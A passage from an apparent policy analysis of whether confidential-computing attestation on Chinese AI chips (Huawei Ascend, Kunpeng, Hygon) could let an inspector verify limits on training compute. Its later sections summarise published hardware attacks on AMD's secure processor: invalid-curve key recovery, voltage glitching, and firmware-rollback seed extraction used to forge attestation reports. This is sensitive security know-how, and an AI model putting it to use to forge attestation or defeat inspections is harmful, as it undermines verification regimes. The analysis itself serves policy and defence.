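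Huawei describes a stronger arrangement for servers that pair Kunpeng with Ascend, in which each chip has its own root of trust and attests its own software, and a security protocol protects the bus between them. Huawei mentions a "cross-device trust transfer protocol" but doesn't give its messages. The inspector would want to know whether either chip's report identifies the other, which is also unclear from Hygon's reports for its processors and DCUs.

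Huawei's best example of the technology in use is Celia, the assistant on its phones. When a request is too demanding for the phone, Celia encrypts it and sends it to a cloud server that has passed TPM-based attestation. The model then runs inside the Ascend confidential domain. But Huawei makes the phone, the processor and the accelerator, and runs the service, so Celia's users rely on Huawei whichever component does the checking.

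### A design that does not trust the host

The Zurich prototype has appeared in two versions. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, July 2024) presents a way to run AI models confidentially on an Ascend NPU without trusting any part of the host. *GUARDAIN* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2025), a later version published at a leading security conference, includes tests of both training and inference (running a finished model). Most of the team worked at Huawei, so neither paper is an outside assessment of the company's chips.

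Three parties who distrust one another share the system. A model provider wants to keep its weights secret, a data owner wants to keep its data secret, and a cloud provider runs the server. The design assumes that only the NPU is trustworthy and that the cloud provider may attack the other two parties using full control of the operating system, drivers and AI software. Dhar and colleagues chose not to rely on a confidential virtual machine, partly because researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack the processor features that protect such machines. Their threat model excludes side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing, and attacks that only stop the service.

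A job on the NPU consists of tasks, such as copying two tables of numbers into memory, multiplying them and copying the result out. In GuardAIn, it runs as follows:

1. The model provider and the data owner each agree a secret key with the NPU. During this exchange the NPU sends a signed firmware version, which they can check.
2. The host copies the encrypted model and data into the NPU's memory, along with a list of tasks.
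3. The host orders the NPU to start. The NPU's task scheduler first has the memory manager remove the entries that let the host reach those parts of memory.
4. The NPU checks the tasks, decrypts the model and data, and runs the job.
5. It encrypts the result with the data owner's key, erases the input and gives the host access to those parts of memory again.

The host delegates its memory to the NPU and gets it back only after the NPU has encrypted or erased the contents. The NPU must lock the memory before decrypting the weights, or the host could read them in the interval. The memory manager also refuses overlapping allocations. Otherwise, a host could assign the output to the memory that holds the weights, and part of the model would leave the chip as output.

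### Checking the tasks

Encryption alone would not stop the host from adding an extra task that copied the weights into the output. GuardAIn prevents this with message authentication codes (MACs), short strings that only someone with a secret key can compute. They resemble signatures, except that the same key makes and checks them.

Suppose the job uses three pieces of program code, $B_1$, $B_2$ and $B_3$. The model provider, who shares the key $K_M$ with the NPU, computes a code for each piece and then one for the whole sequence:

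$$m_i = \mathrm{MAC}(K_M, B_i), \qquad m = \mathrm{MAC}(K_M,\; m_1 \,\|\, m_2 \,\|\, m_3)$$

The host loads the pieces and sends the data owner the list $A$ of their addresses in the NPU's memory. The data owner, who shares the key $K_D$ with the NPU, approves both the addresses and the sequence:

$$P_1 = \mathrm{MAC}(K_D, A), \qquad P_2 = \mathrm{MAC}(K_D, m)$$

Once the memory is locked, the NPU reads the addresses from the actual task list and recomputes $P_1$. It then decrypts the code at those addresses and recomputes $m$ and $P_2$. If the host has swapped two tasks, the addresses are in the wrong order and the recomputed $P_1$ does not match. If the host has replaced a piece of code, the check on that piece fails. In either case, the NPU aborts the job.

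Dhar and colleagues call this "task attestation", but it differs from the attestation an inspector needs. The NPU does the checking itself and doesn't send an outsider a signed list of what it ran. The NPU runs a job because the key holders approved it beforehand. In a commercial cloud, those key holders want protection from the operator. In an inspected data centre, the operator would probably own the model and the data, hold both keys, and be able to approve any job.

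An agreement could add a third key, held by the inspector, and require her code as well before the NPU ran any job. This seems a modest change, since the firmware already checks two codes for every job. But it would give her a veto, much as joint control of a TPCM's policy would, and China could object for the same reasons.

Her approval would also not cover the number of training steps, which she might want to know. For training, GuardAIn combines the forward pass (the model's prediction), the backward pass (which works out how to correct the weights) and the update into one sequence of tasks. The chip repeats this sequence for every batch of data, and the protocol does not count the repetitions. A run of 1,000 steps and a run of a million could use the same code in the same order.

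An inspector would also need to verify the chip's identity, which depends on a root key that the manufacturer burns into each NPU. Dhar and colleagues assume that nobody can extract this key, but the factory might have kept a copy, as with other vendors' chips. They also assume that the cloud provider has the certificate system needed to authenticate the NPU's keys. In an inspection, an operator who could issue certificates could issue one for a fake NPU, so the inspector would have to insist on a certificate chain from Huawei's own root.

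### The Ascend 910A test

The team built GuardAIn on an Ascend 910A, an NPU with 32 cores for AI arithmetic, four general-purpose cores, and 32 gigabytes of memory. They added about 2,000 lines of code across the firmware, driver and supporting software. The encryption runs on the general-purpose cores and uses AES rather than SM4. Programs written in PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, ran without changes.

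The inference experiments used GPT-Neo, with 125 million parameters, and several versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and CodeLlama, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The training experiments used two image classifiers and a language model with 162 million parameters.

| Test on one Ascend 910A | Added time |
|---|---|
| GPT-Neo inference, input of 50 tokens | 16.03% |
| GPT-Neo inference, input of 2,000 tokens | 0.91% |
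| Llama3-ChatQA-1.5-8B inference, input of about 2,000 tokens | 0.028% |
| Training the ResNet-152 image classifier | 0.00034% |
| Training the 162-million-parameter language model | 0.16% |

GuardAIn's overhead shrinks for larger jobs because the arithmetic grows faster than the amount of data to encrypt. The NPU decrypts the weights only once, when it loads the model. Loading GPT-Neo took 50 to 71 per cent longer with GuardAIn, a difference of only 0.17 seconds.

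These figures are good evidence that encryption and task checks need not slow a single NPU much, but they would not carry over to every design. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *SoK*, a 2026 review of 51 accelerator enclave designs, simulated language models on a system where the processor and the NPU encrypted their own memory in different block sizes. Constant conversion between the two formats added 40 to 45 per cent to text generation time. GuardAIn avoids this slowdown by leaving the data unencrypted in the NPU's memory while the job runs.

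There is less evidence for security than for performance. Dhar and colleagues describe their own security analysis as informal. Outsiders would struggle to repeat the work on hardware, because secure boot would reject their altered firmware. The inspector could ask Huawei to sign a test version for a laboratory that both governments accepted.

GuardAIn's largest limitation is that it protects one chip at a time. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters takes up 147 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so the weights alone would fill more than four 910As. Chips that share a model must constantly exchange intermediate results, and GuardAIn would have to encrypt each one before it left a chip. The link between 910As carries 60 gigabytes a second. In the tests, the four general-purpose cores encrypted at most 6.1 gigabytes a second, and about 1.6 when the data came in larger pieces. Encrypting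 all traffic this way would cut the link to about a tenth of its speed at best. Dhar and colleagues conclude that encrypting this traffic would take dedicated hardware.

GuardAIn can run separate copies of a model on separate NPUs, which suits a chatbot with many users. That would not be enough for training, because the chips have to combine their corrections to the weights after each batch, even when every chip has a full copy of the model.

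### How Nvidia compares

The obvious commercial comparison is Nvidia's H100, which has a hardware root of trust with a key in read-only memory, an encryption engine and a controller that restricts access from the host. According to Wang and colleagues, the chip's attestation evidence consists of hashes, boot logs and certificates. A verifier can send this evidence to Nvidia's remote attestation service, which compares the hashes with reference values. Another service checks whether the certificates are still valid.

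Nvidia could therefore issue the chip's identity, supply the approved hashes and judge the result. Huawei would have the same power over an Ascend report, so a Chinese inspector in an American data centre would have the same reason to worry as a foreign inspector in a Chinese one. Nvidia's advantage for a verifier is that its procedure is already a public service that customers use.

| What the verifier needs to know | Nvidia H100 | Ascend, as Huawei describes it | GuardAIn prototype |
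|---|---|---|---|
| Whose root of trust | Nvidia's | Huawei's | Huawei's |
| What the chip measures | Firmware and boot state | NPU software and security status | Firmware, then the code for each job |
| Trusted software on the host | A confidential virtual machine with the driver | None for NPU TEE; a Kunpeng virtual machine in the paired system | None |
| Check on the order of tasks | No | Not described | Yes, inside the NPU |
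| Links between accelerators | Advertised for later generations | Described in outline, with more planned | Not built |

The H100's report doesn't identify the training program. That evidence has to come from a confidential virtual machine on the server's main processor. The virtual machine contains the driver and AI software, and it has its own report, backed by a root of trust from Intel, AMD or another company. In one common arrangement, the processor maker's service also collects the GPU's evidence. Wang and colleagues object that this reveals sensitive details about the accelerator to the processor maker and requires everyone to trust that company fully, and they suggest separating the two checks. Separation would also help an inspector, because one company could not falsify both reports by itself, but in a server with Kunpeng and Ascend chips, both reports would come from Huawei.

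Wang and colleagues found that, among accelerator makers, only Nvidia, Graphcore and Huawei had complete attestation, each on particular chips. Their source for Huawei is GuardAIn, which shows that an Ascend 910A can support attestation when Huawei's researchers change its firmware, but not that the chips in Chinese data centres already support it.

Nvidia says it supports encryption of NVLink, the direct connection between its GPUs, starting with Blackwell, the generation after the H100. It also says its newer Vera Rubin system extends confidential computing to a rack of 72 GPUs. Even if both claims are true, a run on thousands of GPUs would still send traffic between racks over a network that needs separate protection.

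### A training run on thousands of chips

Suppose an agreement limits the computation that China may use to train one model, and an operator declares a run on 10,000 Ascend chips. The inspector sends each chip a nonce and gets back 10,000 valid reports, each with a different identity. Like the reports from Hygon's DCU, these would give the inspector a good inventory of the chips but would not show what the chips were doing.

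To connect the chips to one run, the verifier would need evidence about the network. Huawei proposes a system, Unisec, that forms trusted groups for particular tasks and admits only chips and servers that have passed measurement. The members share a master key, derive separate keys for each session, and encrypt their traffic in hardware at speeds from hundreds of gigabits to terabits a second. If this works as described, it would remove the bottleneck that confined GuardAIn to a single NPU.

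Huawei designed these groups to keep attackers out, but they could also produce a record of which chips took part. An approved program in a Kunpeng confidential virtual machine could control admission, give the key only to chips with valid reports, and sign a log of when each chip joined and left. The log would have to handle frequent changes. If each chip failed once every five years on average, five or six of the 10,000 would drop out each day.

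With such a log, the inspector could limit the size of the run without asking the chips to count their calculations. Say each chip can perform at most $3 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second and all 10,000 belong to the group for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. The group cannot have performed more than

$$10^4 \times (3 \times 10^{14}) \times (2.6 \times 10^6) \approx 8 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. The true figure would be lower, because chips spend part of their time waiting for one another. If the agreement's limit were $10^{25}$, she would not need to know how much lower.

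This ceiling covers only the declared group. An operator could stop just below the limit, save the weights and continue on chips he never declared. Confidential computing would not prevent this, since he owns the model and has the decryption key. The approved program could log a hash of the weights at the start and end of each declared run. The inspector could then recognise a later run that began from weights with no recorded history, but only if the operator declared that run too.

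The shared master key is another weak point. Someone who extracted it from one of the 10,000 chips might be able to add undeclared chips to the traffic without an entry in the log. Unisec derives keys from several master keys to limit the harm from a leak. The inspector would need to know how many chips share each master key and how often the group replaces those master keys.

Much of this is still planned. Huawei lists confidential computing across a "superpod", its term for a cluster that works as a single large machine, as a future development. It also plans a system for Huawei Cloud in which several roots of trust would verify the processors and accelerators, so a customer could check a whole cluster with one request. Spreading the keys across several roots would protect the cluster if one root failed or an attacker broke into it.

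Comparing reports from many chips would help a foreign verifier less if Huawei controlled all the roots of trust. Every NPU of the same model would probably run the same firmware, so if Huawei signed a version that gave false measurements, the operator could install it on all 10,000 chips at once. Their reports would all agree, and after checking one, the verifier would learn nothing more about whether the firmware measured correctly by checking the other 9,999.

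## How much of this hardware is foreign in design or manufacture?

Hygon's first processors came from an American design, Huawei's Kunpeng follows a British specification, and many Ascend chips contain Taiwanese silicon and Korean memory. A US inspector might hope that these foreign companies could tell her things about the chips that the Chinese vendors would not, and China might worry that they could. How much a company could reveal depends on which part it contributed, because one that knows a circuit's layout may have no access to the firmware or the signing key.

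### What AMD licensed to Hygon

In February 2016 AMD formed two joint ventures with Hygon, which American documents often call THATIC. According to AMD's 2019 annual report, AMD paid for its shares with patents and the Chinese side financed the business. AMD also licensed technology to the ventures for $293 million, payable as they reached milestones, plus a royalty on sales. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Will Add AMD's China Joint Venture to Entity List* reported AMD's stakes in June 2019, and they were unchanged in March 2022, when Hygon answered questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange before selling shares there.

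| | Haiguang Microelectronics | Haiguang Integrated Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's stake, 2019 and 2022 | 51% | 30% |
| Hygon's stake, 2019 and 2022 | 49% | 70% |
| Business, 2025 | Designs processor cores | Designs and sells processors |
| Licence fees owed to AMD | $71 million | $309 million |
| Revenue, 2025 | 4.4 billion yuan | 11.7 billion yuan |

In its reply to the exchange, Hygon said the fees covered both CPU and GPU technology. They total $380 million, which is $87 million more than the 2016 licence. AMD recorded nearly the same amount, $86 million, in 2018 under a second agreement signed in March 2017, so that agreement probably covered the GPU technology. If so, Hygon's DCU accelerator also began with an AMD design.

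Feng's patches showed that Hygon replaced AMD's algorithms for signatures, key exchange, hashing and encryption with SM2, SM3 and SM4. Cutress (2019), in *Vulnerability in AMD’s Secure Encrypted Virtualization for EPYC*, also lists elliptic-curve cryptography among the units the venture changed in Dhyana, its version of AMD's EPYC server chip. He describes AMD's secure processor as a hardened Arm core. If Hygon kept that core, its root of trust runs on a British-designed core in a chip derived from an American one.

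### What ended in 2019

In early June 2019, before the US government acted, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that the company was not licensing further designs to the venture. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Not Conducting Further Technology Transfers of x86 IP to China JV* (2019), this limited Hygon to Zen, the design behind AMD's first EPYC chips, and excluded its successor, Zen 2.

Later that month the US Commerce Department put Hygon and both ventures on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. The department's reason was that Sugon, a supercomputer maker and Hygon shareholder, had publicly acknowledged military customers. The Wall Street Journal then reported that AMD had improperly passed on critical technology, which AMD denied (Pressman, 2019, *AMD Denies Improperly Giving Sensitive Chip Technology to China*). According to TechNode's *AMD claims no wrongdoing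 in passing US chip tech to China* (2019), the US Treasury had agreed that the deal fell outside its reviews of foreign investment.

AMD stopped providing technical services after the listing, and Hygon told investors that it developed its later products itself (海光信息, 2022), so AMD could no longer see new Hygon designs. The licence survived, however, and Hygon could still build on the older AMD design. In 2022 it reported that nothing had yet restricted its use of AMD's technology.

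AMD may know something about Hygon 2, the first generation with CSV, because most of the work on it must date from the partnership. Feng tested his patches on a Hygon chip in April 2019, two months before the listing, and a customer received samples of Hygon 2 that June. CSV3 came with Hygon 5, long after AMD's support had ended. The inspector needs CSV3 for the fuller version of Hygon's report, so AMD knows least about the Hygon chips that would serve her best.

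Later Hygon processors still take at least their x86 compatibility and the general design of CSV from AMD. It is harder to establish from company filings how much of AMD's circuitry remains. Under the licence, AMD may use technology that Hygon derives from AMD's designs. Hygon told the exchange that AMD was unlikely to do so because the two companies' products had diverged, but acknowledged that the arrangement could let more people learn its secrets. AMD's right to use the technology is much less useful to the inspector than a current set of design files would be.

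Hygon originally bought the circuits that connect its chips to memory, PCIe devices and USB from foreign suppliers, but by March 2022 it had Chinese or in-house substitutes for its newest generation. Hygon claims in its annual report (海光信息, *2025年年度报告*, 2026) that it designed its own microcode, the small internal programs that carry out complex instructions, and that its processors have a built-in TPCM and TCM 2.0. The report ranks its five largest suppliers, which account for 53 per cent of purchases, but does not name them. An inspector would have to ask Hygon which foundry made a given chip.

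### Arm in Kunpeng

Arm publishes a specification that covers the instructions a processor must carry out and security features such as TrustZone. A chipmaker can license a finished Arm core, or license only the specification and design its own core. Huawei has long presented its Kunpeng server cores as its own work, which would mean it licensed only the specification for them.

This hardware still depends considerably on foreign design. According to Huawei's documentation, the new Kunpeng 950 bases confidential computing on Arm's TrustZone and on CCA, the newer Arm design that virtCCA imitated on older chips. The Kunpeng 950's software kit provides attestation and device assignment, as Huawei's older systems do, and also speeds up the SM algorithms. Arm designed the basic division between protected and unprotected software, and programmers outside China know it well.

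Arm's published specification describes how a Kunpeng processor should behave, so the inspector could write tests from it without Huawei's help. Any failure would need explaining, but a chip that passed could still contain an extra instruction that unlocks the secure world, because nobody can test every possible sequence of inputs. If Huawei designed the core, Arm has no drawing of the circuit to compare with a sample, whereas AMD has drawings of the design Hygon started from.

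### Who made the Ascend chips

Huawei designs its Ascend chips in China, but foreign factories made much of what is inside them. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, examined several samples of the Ascend 910C. It found processor dies from TSMC and an older type of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (3 October 2025). A die is a single piece of silicon, and HBM is a stack of memory dies that sits beside the processor and feeds it data.

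TSMC replied that the dies appeared to match ones TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that TSMC had since stopped making them. It also said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020, according to a forum's copy of the Bloomberg article *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*. Both statements could be true if another company placed the orders, as in the front-company allegation CSIS reported.

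CSIS's sources put the stockpile at more than two million dies, enough for a million 910Cs because each uses two, according to a TrendForce summary. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 2.9 million, enough for about 1.45 million chips. The Chinese foundry SMIC can make the same dies, but SemiAnalysis judged that TSMC had made the vast majority, in a passage quoted on TechPowerUp. An inspector can't tell from the model number which foundry made a particular 910C.

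Production is shifting to China in 2026. Epoch AI, a research institute, puts Huawei's output that year at 1.5 million Ascend chips, up from 800,000 in 2025, and divides it by type of memory:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of the processor dies | Likely source of the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | SMIC | CXMT, a Chinese company |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Mostly TSMC, from stock | Samsung stock, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
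| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | SMIC | CXMT and XMC, both Chinese |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | SMIC | Smuggled HBM |

By these figures, 510,000 of the chips, about a third, have foreign memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign stockpile by the end of 2026, though it calls the exact mix uncertain. TrendForce relayed a report that the 950PR uses Huawei's own HBM, but Epoch AI thinks the chip's memory is closer to LPDDR, which is cheaper and slower. When Huawei announced the chip, it did not disclose how it made the memory or which foundry made the processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Ascend roadmap backed by in-house HBM*.

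Phone chips provide better evidence of what SMIC can do. In December 2025 TechInsights found that SMIC had made Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor with an improved version of its process (Bloomberg, *China’s Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds*, 2025). In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) identified the process as N+3, which Epoch AI expects for the Ascend 950, and measured its most closely spaced wires at 32.5 nanometres apart. SMIC still relies on American, Dutch and Japanese machines, but the companies that sell them don't learn which circuits SMIC prints.

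### Four kinds of control

For the inspector, it matters less how much of a chip is foreign than who controls the parts that produce an attestation.

| | Hygon processor | Kunpeng | Ascend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Hygon, starting from AMD's Zen | Huawei, to Arm's specification | Huawei |
| Fabrication | A foundry that Hygon would have to name | A foundry that Huawei would have to name | TSMC for the 910C samples; probably SMIC for the 950 |
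| Firmware | Hygon | Huawei | Huawei |
| Root signing key | Hygon | Huawei | Huawei |

The foreign companies appear only in the first two rows. A false report needs only the last two, whoever designed and made the chip.

AMD's 51 per cent stake in one of the two Hygon ventures does not by itself show that it has any control over Hygon's firmware or root key. AMD does not treat that venture as a subsidiary in its accounts, whereas Hygon lists both ventures as its own. Important decisions need the approval of three quarters of the venture's directors, so AMD might be able to block some of them but could not make them alone. Nothing in these arrangements gives AMD custody of the root key.

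Hygon's other owners are Chinese. The US Commerce Department said in 2019 that Sugon held a majority of the company. Hygon reported that, as of March 2022, Sugon held 32.1 per cent and state investors from Chengdu held 19.5 per cent, with no controlling shareholder. On either account, China's government has far more influence than AMD over Hygon, which holds the key.

### Comparing a chip with its drawings

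Foreign design and fabrication could still help with a different check, which is whether the physical chip matches its documentation. A chip's layout is a set of drawings, one for each layer, that show every shape the factory has to print. The foundry turns them into masks, which work like stencils. Suppose TSMC gave the inspector its mask data for the processor die in the 910C. A laboratory could then proceed as follows:

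1. The inspector picks chips at random from those the operator has declared, and the laboratory removes their packaging.
2. It strips each die one layer at a time and photographs every layer with an electron microscope.
3. Software lines up the photographs with the mask data and marks any shape that is missing, added or moved.

A 910C die measures about 665 square millimetres. At 5 nanometres per pixel, a picture of one layer would have about 27 trillion pixels, and a modern chip has more than ten layers of wiring. The laboratory could avoid most of this work by photographing only the security module, the boot memory and the circuits around them, but it would then miss a change elsewhere, such as an extra connection that let the host read protected memory.

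The size of the sample depends on the suspected cheat. If the vendor altered the masks, every chip has the alteration and one sample may be enough. If the operator mixed a few altered chips with genuine ones, the inspector would need many more. When a fraction $f$ of the chips are altered, the chance that a random sample of $n$ includes at least one is about

$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

If $f$ is 1 per cent, the verifier needs to sample about 300 chips for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one affected chip. The examination destroys each chip, so at $20,000 each, Epoch AI's assumed price for a 950DT, the chips alone would cost $6 million.

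The comparison could provide evidence about a chip's first boot code, which is part of the root of trust. Manufacturers often put this code in read-only memory, where the shapes on one layer determine each bit, so the mask data includes the code. Nothing else on the machine can measure it, but the laboratory could read it from a sample, and reviewers could study what it does.

Each chip has a different signing key, so the key can't be in the masks, which are the same for every chip. Either the factory writes the key into the chip afterwards or the chip generates it. Even if the laboratory managed to read a key from a sample, it would not learn whether somebody else had a copy.

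TSMC's data would also cover a shrinking share of the hardware. By Epoch AI's estimate, 910Cs make up about 29 per cent of Ascend production in 2026, and the stockpile they are made from is running out. SMIC would have the mask data for the Ascend 950, so a verifier would be comparing the chip with data from another company under Chinese jurisdiction.

### What later changes could hide

AMD's knowledge is harder to use than TSMC's because a Hygon chip is not a copy of an AMD chip. With limited exceptions, AMD's contract with the foundry GlobalFoundries required AMD to buy processors made on processes larger than 7 nanometres there, so GlobalFoundries should have masks for AMD's first EPYC chips. Hygon's different cryptographic circuits would have required different masks. If Hygon also moved to another foundry, nearly every shape on the masks would change, even for circuits that do the same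 job.

The laboratory would then have to reconstruct the circuit from its photographs and compare the logic with AMD's. This might work well for Dhyana, because engineers could set aside the blocks that match and concentrate on the rest. But the rest would include the cryptography, which AMD did not design and on which every attestation depends. In a later processor, engineers might find thousands of differences, nearly all with innocent explanations, and a designer could hide a backdoor among the improvements.

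Some changes do not appear in the chip's layout. Hygon can load new microcode that changes how an instruction behaves, and it can replace the secure processor's firmware. Fuses that the factory sets after printing can turn a debugging port on or off. In 2013 researchers described how to weaken a random number generator by altering only the chemical doping of a few transistors. The wiring still looks normal. Such an attack could produce the predictable $k$ that exposes an SM2 private key, and an ordinary comparison of the chip with its masks might miss it.

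AMD would also not be a neutral witness. It earns royalties when Hygon sells chips, and its share of the ventures' 2021 profit was 226 million yuan, although the ventures had not paid out any profits by the end of that year. China could object that AMD answers to the US government and might invent a fault. A comparison by a joint laboratory, with engineers from both countries looking at the same photographs, would address both objections better than AMD's word.

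For a US verifier, foreign content is at most a modest advantage. It can provide a reference for examining early Hygon chips and the Ascend chips that TSMC made, but it doesn't justify more confidence in a signature from either vendor. Shared designs can also bring shared flaws, which would help an attacker as well as an examiner.

### Should foreign content worry China?

In the H20 dispute, China worried that the chips could be tracked or disabled remotely. Either would be much easier for a foreign company that controlled the firmware or the keys. AMD controls neither in a Hygon processor, nor does Arm in a Kunpeng. Arm can withhold future versions of its specification, but the specification gives it no way to revoke a Chinese server's certificate.

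A licence can make a foreign design easier to check. Hygon told the exchange that its engineers had gone through the whole design process for their first processor, working from AMD's technology. This gave them a much better chance of noticing something suspicious than a customer who buys a finished H20. How much better depends on what AMD gave them, because a circuit's source code is much easier to read and question than a finished layout.

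The foreign connecting circuits in early Hygon chips fall between these cases. All data on its way to memory passes through one of them, so a spy could intercept it there, but in a CSV guest the processor should already have encrypted private data by that point. The PCIe circuit would expose more, because it carries the data that the guest shares with the host.

Ascend's foreign parts give China more reason for concern. Huawei does not claim that an Ascend NPU encrypts its memory, so the Korean HBM may hold a model's weights unencrypted. TSMC, or somebody working there, could in principle have added a hidden circuit to the processor die. But a memory chip has no network connection, so it could send data out only with the help of other hardware or software. And if front companies did order the dies, TSMC may not have known they were for Huawei, which would make a targeted alteration less likely.

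China's buying decisions suggest that it accepts processors derived from American designs when the firmware and keys are Chinese. According to Hygon's reply, servers with its second-generation processors entered a special procurement catalogue after tests by a designated evaluation body. Hygon now sells processors to Chinese telecoms, finance and transport companies, and advertises the chips as secure and under domestic control.

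Supply is a more serious worry for China. In its 2025 report, Hygon warns that suppliers might stop working with it because it is on the Entity List, and that replacing them would be expensive. In 2022 it had not yet renewed its licences with some makers of chip design software. Losing these suppliers could delay its next processor, but would not give a foreign government access to servers already running. As Chinese suppliers replace foreign ones, China will have less reason to worry about either supply or foreign access, but the US inspector will have fewer companies outside China to ask for a drawing.

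## How do these designs hold up against the owner of the machine?

An inspector who has no drawings of a Hygon chip can still look at how similar chips have fared under attack. Hygon's design descends from AMD's, and researchers have been attacking AMD's protected virtual machines since 2017, often successfully. Most of them had a few servers and a small budget, while a government that wanted to cheat on an AI agreement would have thousands of servers and could staff a laboratory.

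### An attacker who owns the building

A product's threat model is the list of attackers it is supposed to withstand. For confidential virtual machines, the list includes a dishonest administrator and a malicious host operating system. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) points out that it has never included someone with physical access to the hardware. Cloud customers can often accept this, because a large provider guards its buildings and has little to gain from physically tampering with its own servers.

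During an inspection, the guards would work for the operator. He may have owned the servers for years before the agreement, so he could have extracted their keys before the inspector sealed anything. He could practise on identical chips and destroy some in the process. The vendor might also help him. Outsiders attacking AMD's secure processor spend much of their time reconstructing undocumented firmware, but an engineer at Hygon could look up how the chip boots.

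Chipmakers generally don't treat a successful physical attack as a fault in the product. When researchers showed in 2025 that they could access Intel's attestation keys by tampering with memory, Intel said it did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. It advised anyone relying on a machine to understand how well its owner protects it, and noted that owners can use certificates to prove which machines they control. Such proof would reassure a customer who trusts the cloud company, but the inspector would learn from it only that the machine belongs to the party she is checking.

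This may be starting to change. AMD lists "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" among the new features of its EPYC 9006 processors, and no earlier generation has such an entry.

### A missing check in 2019

When a customer starts a guest on an AMD server, the customer and the secure processor agree on secret keys by exchanging points on an elliptic curve. The customer sends a point $B$, and the secure processor multiplies it by its private number $k$. Cohen (2019) disclosed in *AMD-SEV* that AMD's firmware never checked whether $B$ was on the right curve. Anyone who could send launch commands to the secure processor, including any operator, could exploit this without special equipment.

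The usual formula for adding points on $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$ does not use $b$, so it also works on points from a curve with a different $b$. An attacker can choose such a point with only a few distinct multiples. If the point has seven, the result reveals the remainder when $k$ is divided by 7. Other points give other remainders, and the attacker can combine them using the Chinese remainder theorem to find $k$. With $k$, the attacker could recover the session keys and any secret the customer sent to the guest at launch.

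AMD's corrected firmware rejects points that are not on the curve, but certificates for keys generated under the old firmware remained valid. Cohen warned that an attacker might therefore still move a guest to a vulnerable machine.

Hygon replaced AMD's curve with SM2's, but that alone would not remove the flaw, because SM2's curve has an equation of the same form and its addition formula also ignores $b$. SM2's key exchange offers better protection, because the standard requires each side to check that the other's random point is on the curve. The secure processor also multiplies by a number that combines its long-term key with a new random one, so remainders from separate attempts would belong to different numbers and could not be combined. If Hygon's firmware follows the standard, the 2019 attack should fail. Confirming this would take the firmware's source code or a test on a chip, and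 neither is public.

The timing gives some reason to ask. Feng posted Hygon's patches after AMD had confirmed the flaw but before it was publicly disclosed. AMD released its fix in June 2019, the same month the US government put Hygon on the Entity List, and no public record shows whether AMD passed the fix on. AMD's own code may have needed more than one correction. *AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing* (Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues, 2022), a security review by Google, lists an "Invalid curve point variant" among its findings.

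### Attacks on the secure processor

A brief voltage drop at the right moment can make a processor skip an instruction or get a comparison wrong. Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, used such drops to make AMD's secure processor accept their public key in place of AMD's and run firmware they had signed. They needed physical access to the motherboard and about $42 of equipment. Preparing a server with a third-generation EPYC chip (Milan) took under four hours, after which the attack worked in about 46 minutes on average. It also worked on the two earlier generations.

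The altered firmware could override a guest's ban on debugging and let the host read the guest's memory, while the guest's attestation report still passed every check. Buhren and Krachenfels also extracted the chips' endorsement keys, which let them use any computer to sign false reports that appeared to come from those chips.

At five hours per server, an operator with 20 sets of equipment, costing $840 in total, would need 250 hours, a little over ten days, to extract the keys from 1,000 such servers. If he did this before declaring the servers, seals and cameras installed afterwards would not help the inspector.

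AMD had designed its versioned key, the VCEK, to limit the damage from old firmware. The chip starts from a secret seed, $s_{255}$, and hashes it repeatedly:

$$s_{v-1} = H(s_v)$$

Firmware with version number $v$ receives the seed $s_v$. It can compute the seeds for older versions but not newer ones, because nobody can reverse the hash. This scheme works only while AMD decides which firmware gets which number. The glitch let Buhren and Krachenfels label their own firmware as version 255 and compute the key for every version, including versions AMD had not yet released.

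Shen and Qin (2026), two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, obtained the same seed on Milan processors without touching the hardware. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, they assume an attacker who controls the host and can install old firmware, which the server's management controller allows. A flaw in how the chip's permanent boot code decrypts firmware let them use an old, validly signed version to run their own code on the secure processor. The chip blocked that code from reading the seed but not from writing to the fuses that store it, which let them recover the seed. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. But nobody can patch the boot code, and Milan processors can't refuse the old firmware, so an operator could use the flaw for as long as the machine runs.

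Nobody has published a test of either attack on a Hygon processor. Hygon's first chips came from AMD's Zen 1, one of the designs that the voltage attack broke, and Hygon's known changes would not stop that attack. A glitch can spoil a comparison of SM3 hashes as easily as a comparison of SHA-256 hashes. CSV3's isolation would not help either, because the secure processor configures it and the attacker would control the secure processor. It is unknown whether later Hygon chips detect voltage drops or repeat important checks.

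The software attack is less likely to work in the same form on Hygon's chips. It relies on a flaw in how Milan checks encrypted firmware, and Milan is a Zen 3 design that AMD did not license to Hygon. Shen and Qin found that Zen 1's method of checking firmware did not have this flaw. Whether Hygon protects its fuses against writing is unknown.

Hygon may be worse off than AMD in another respect, because nothing in its published formats ties the signing key to the firmware build. AMD's chips originally had the same weakness. As Shen and Qin recount, an attacker could install old firmware, extract the fixed key and forge reports for any version. The same attack might work on a Hygon chip that still accepts an old build with an exploitable bug.

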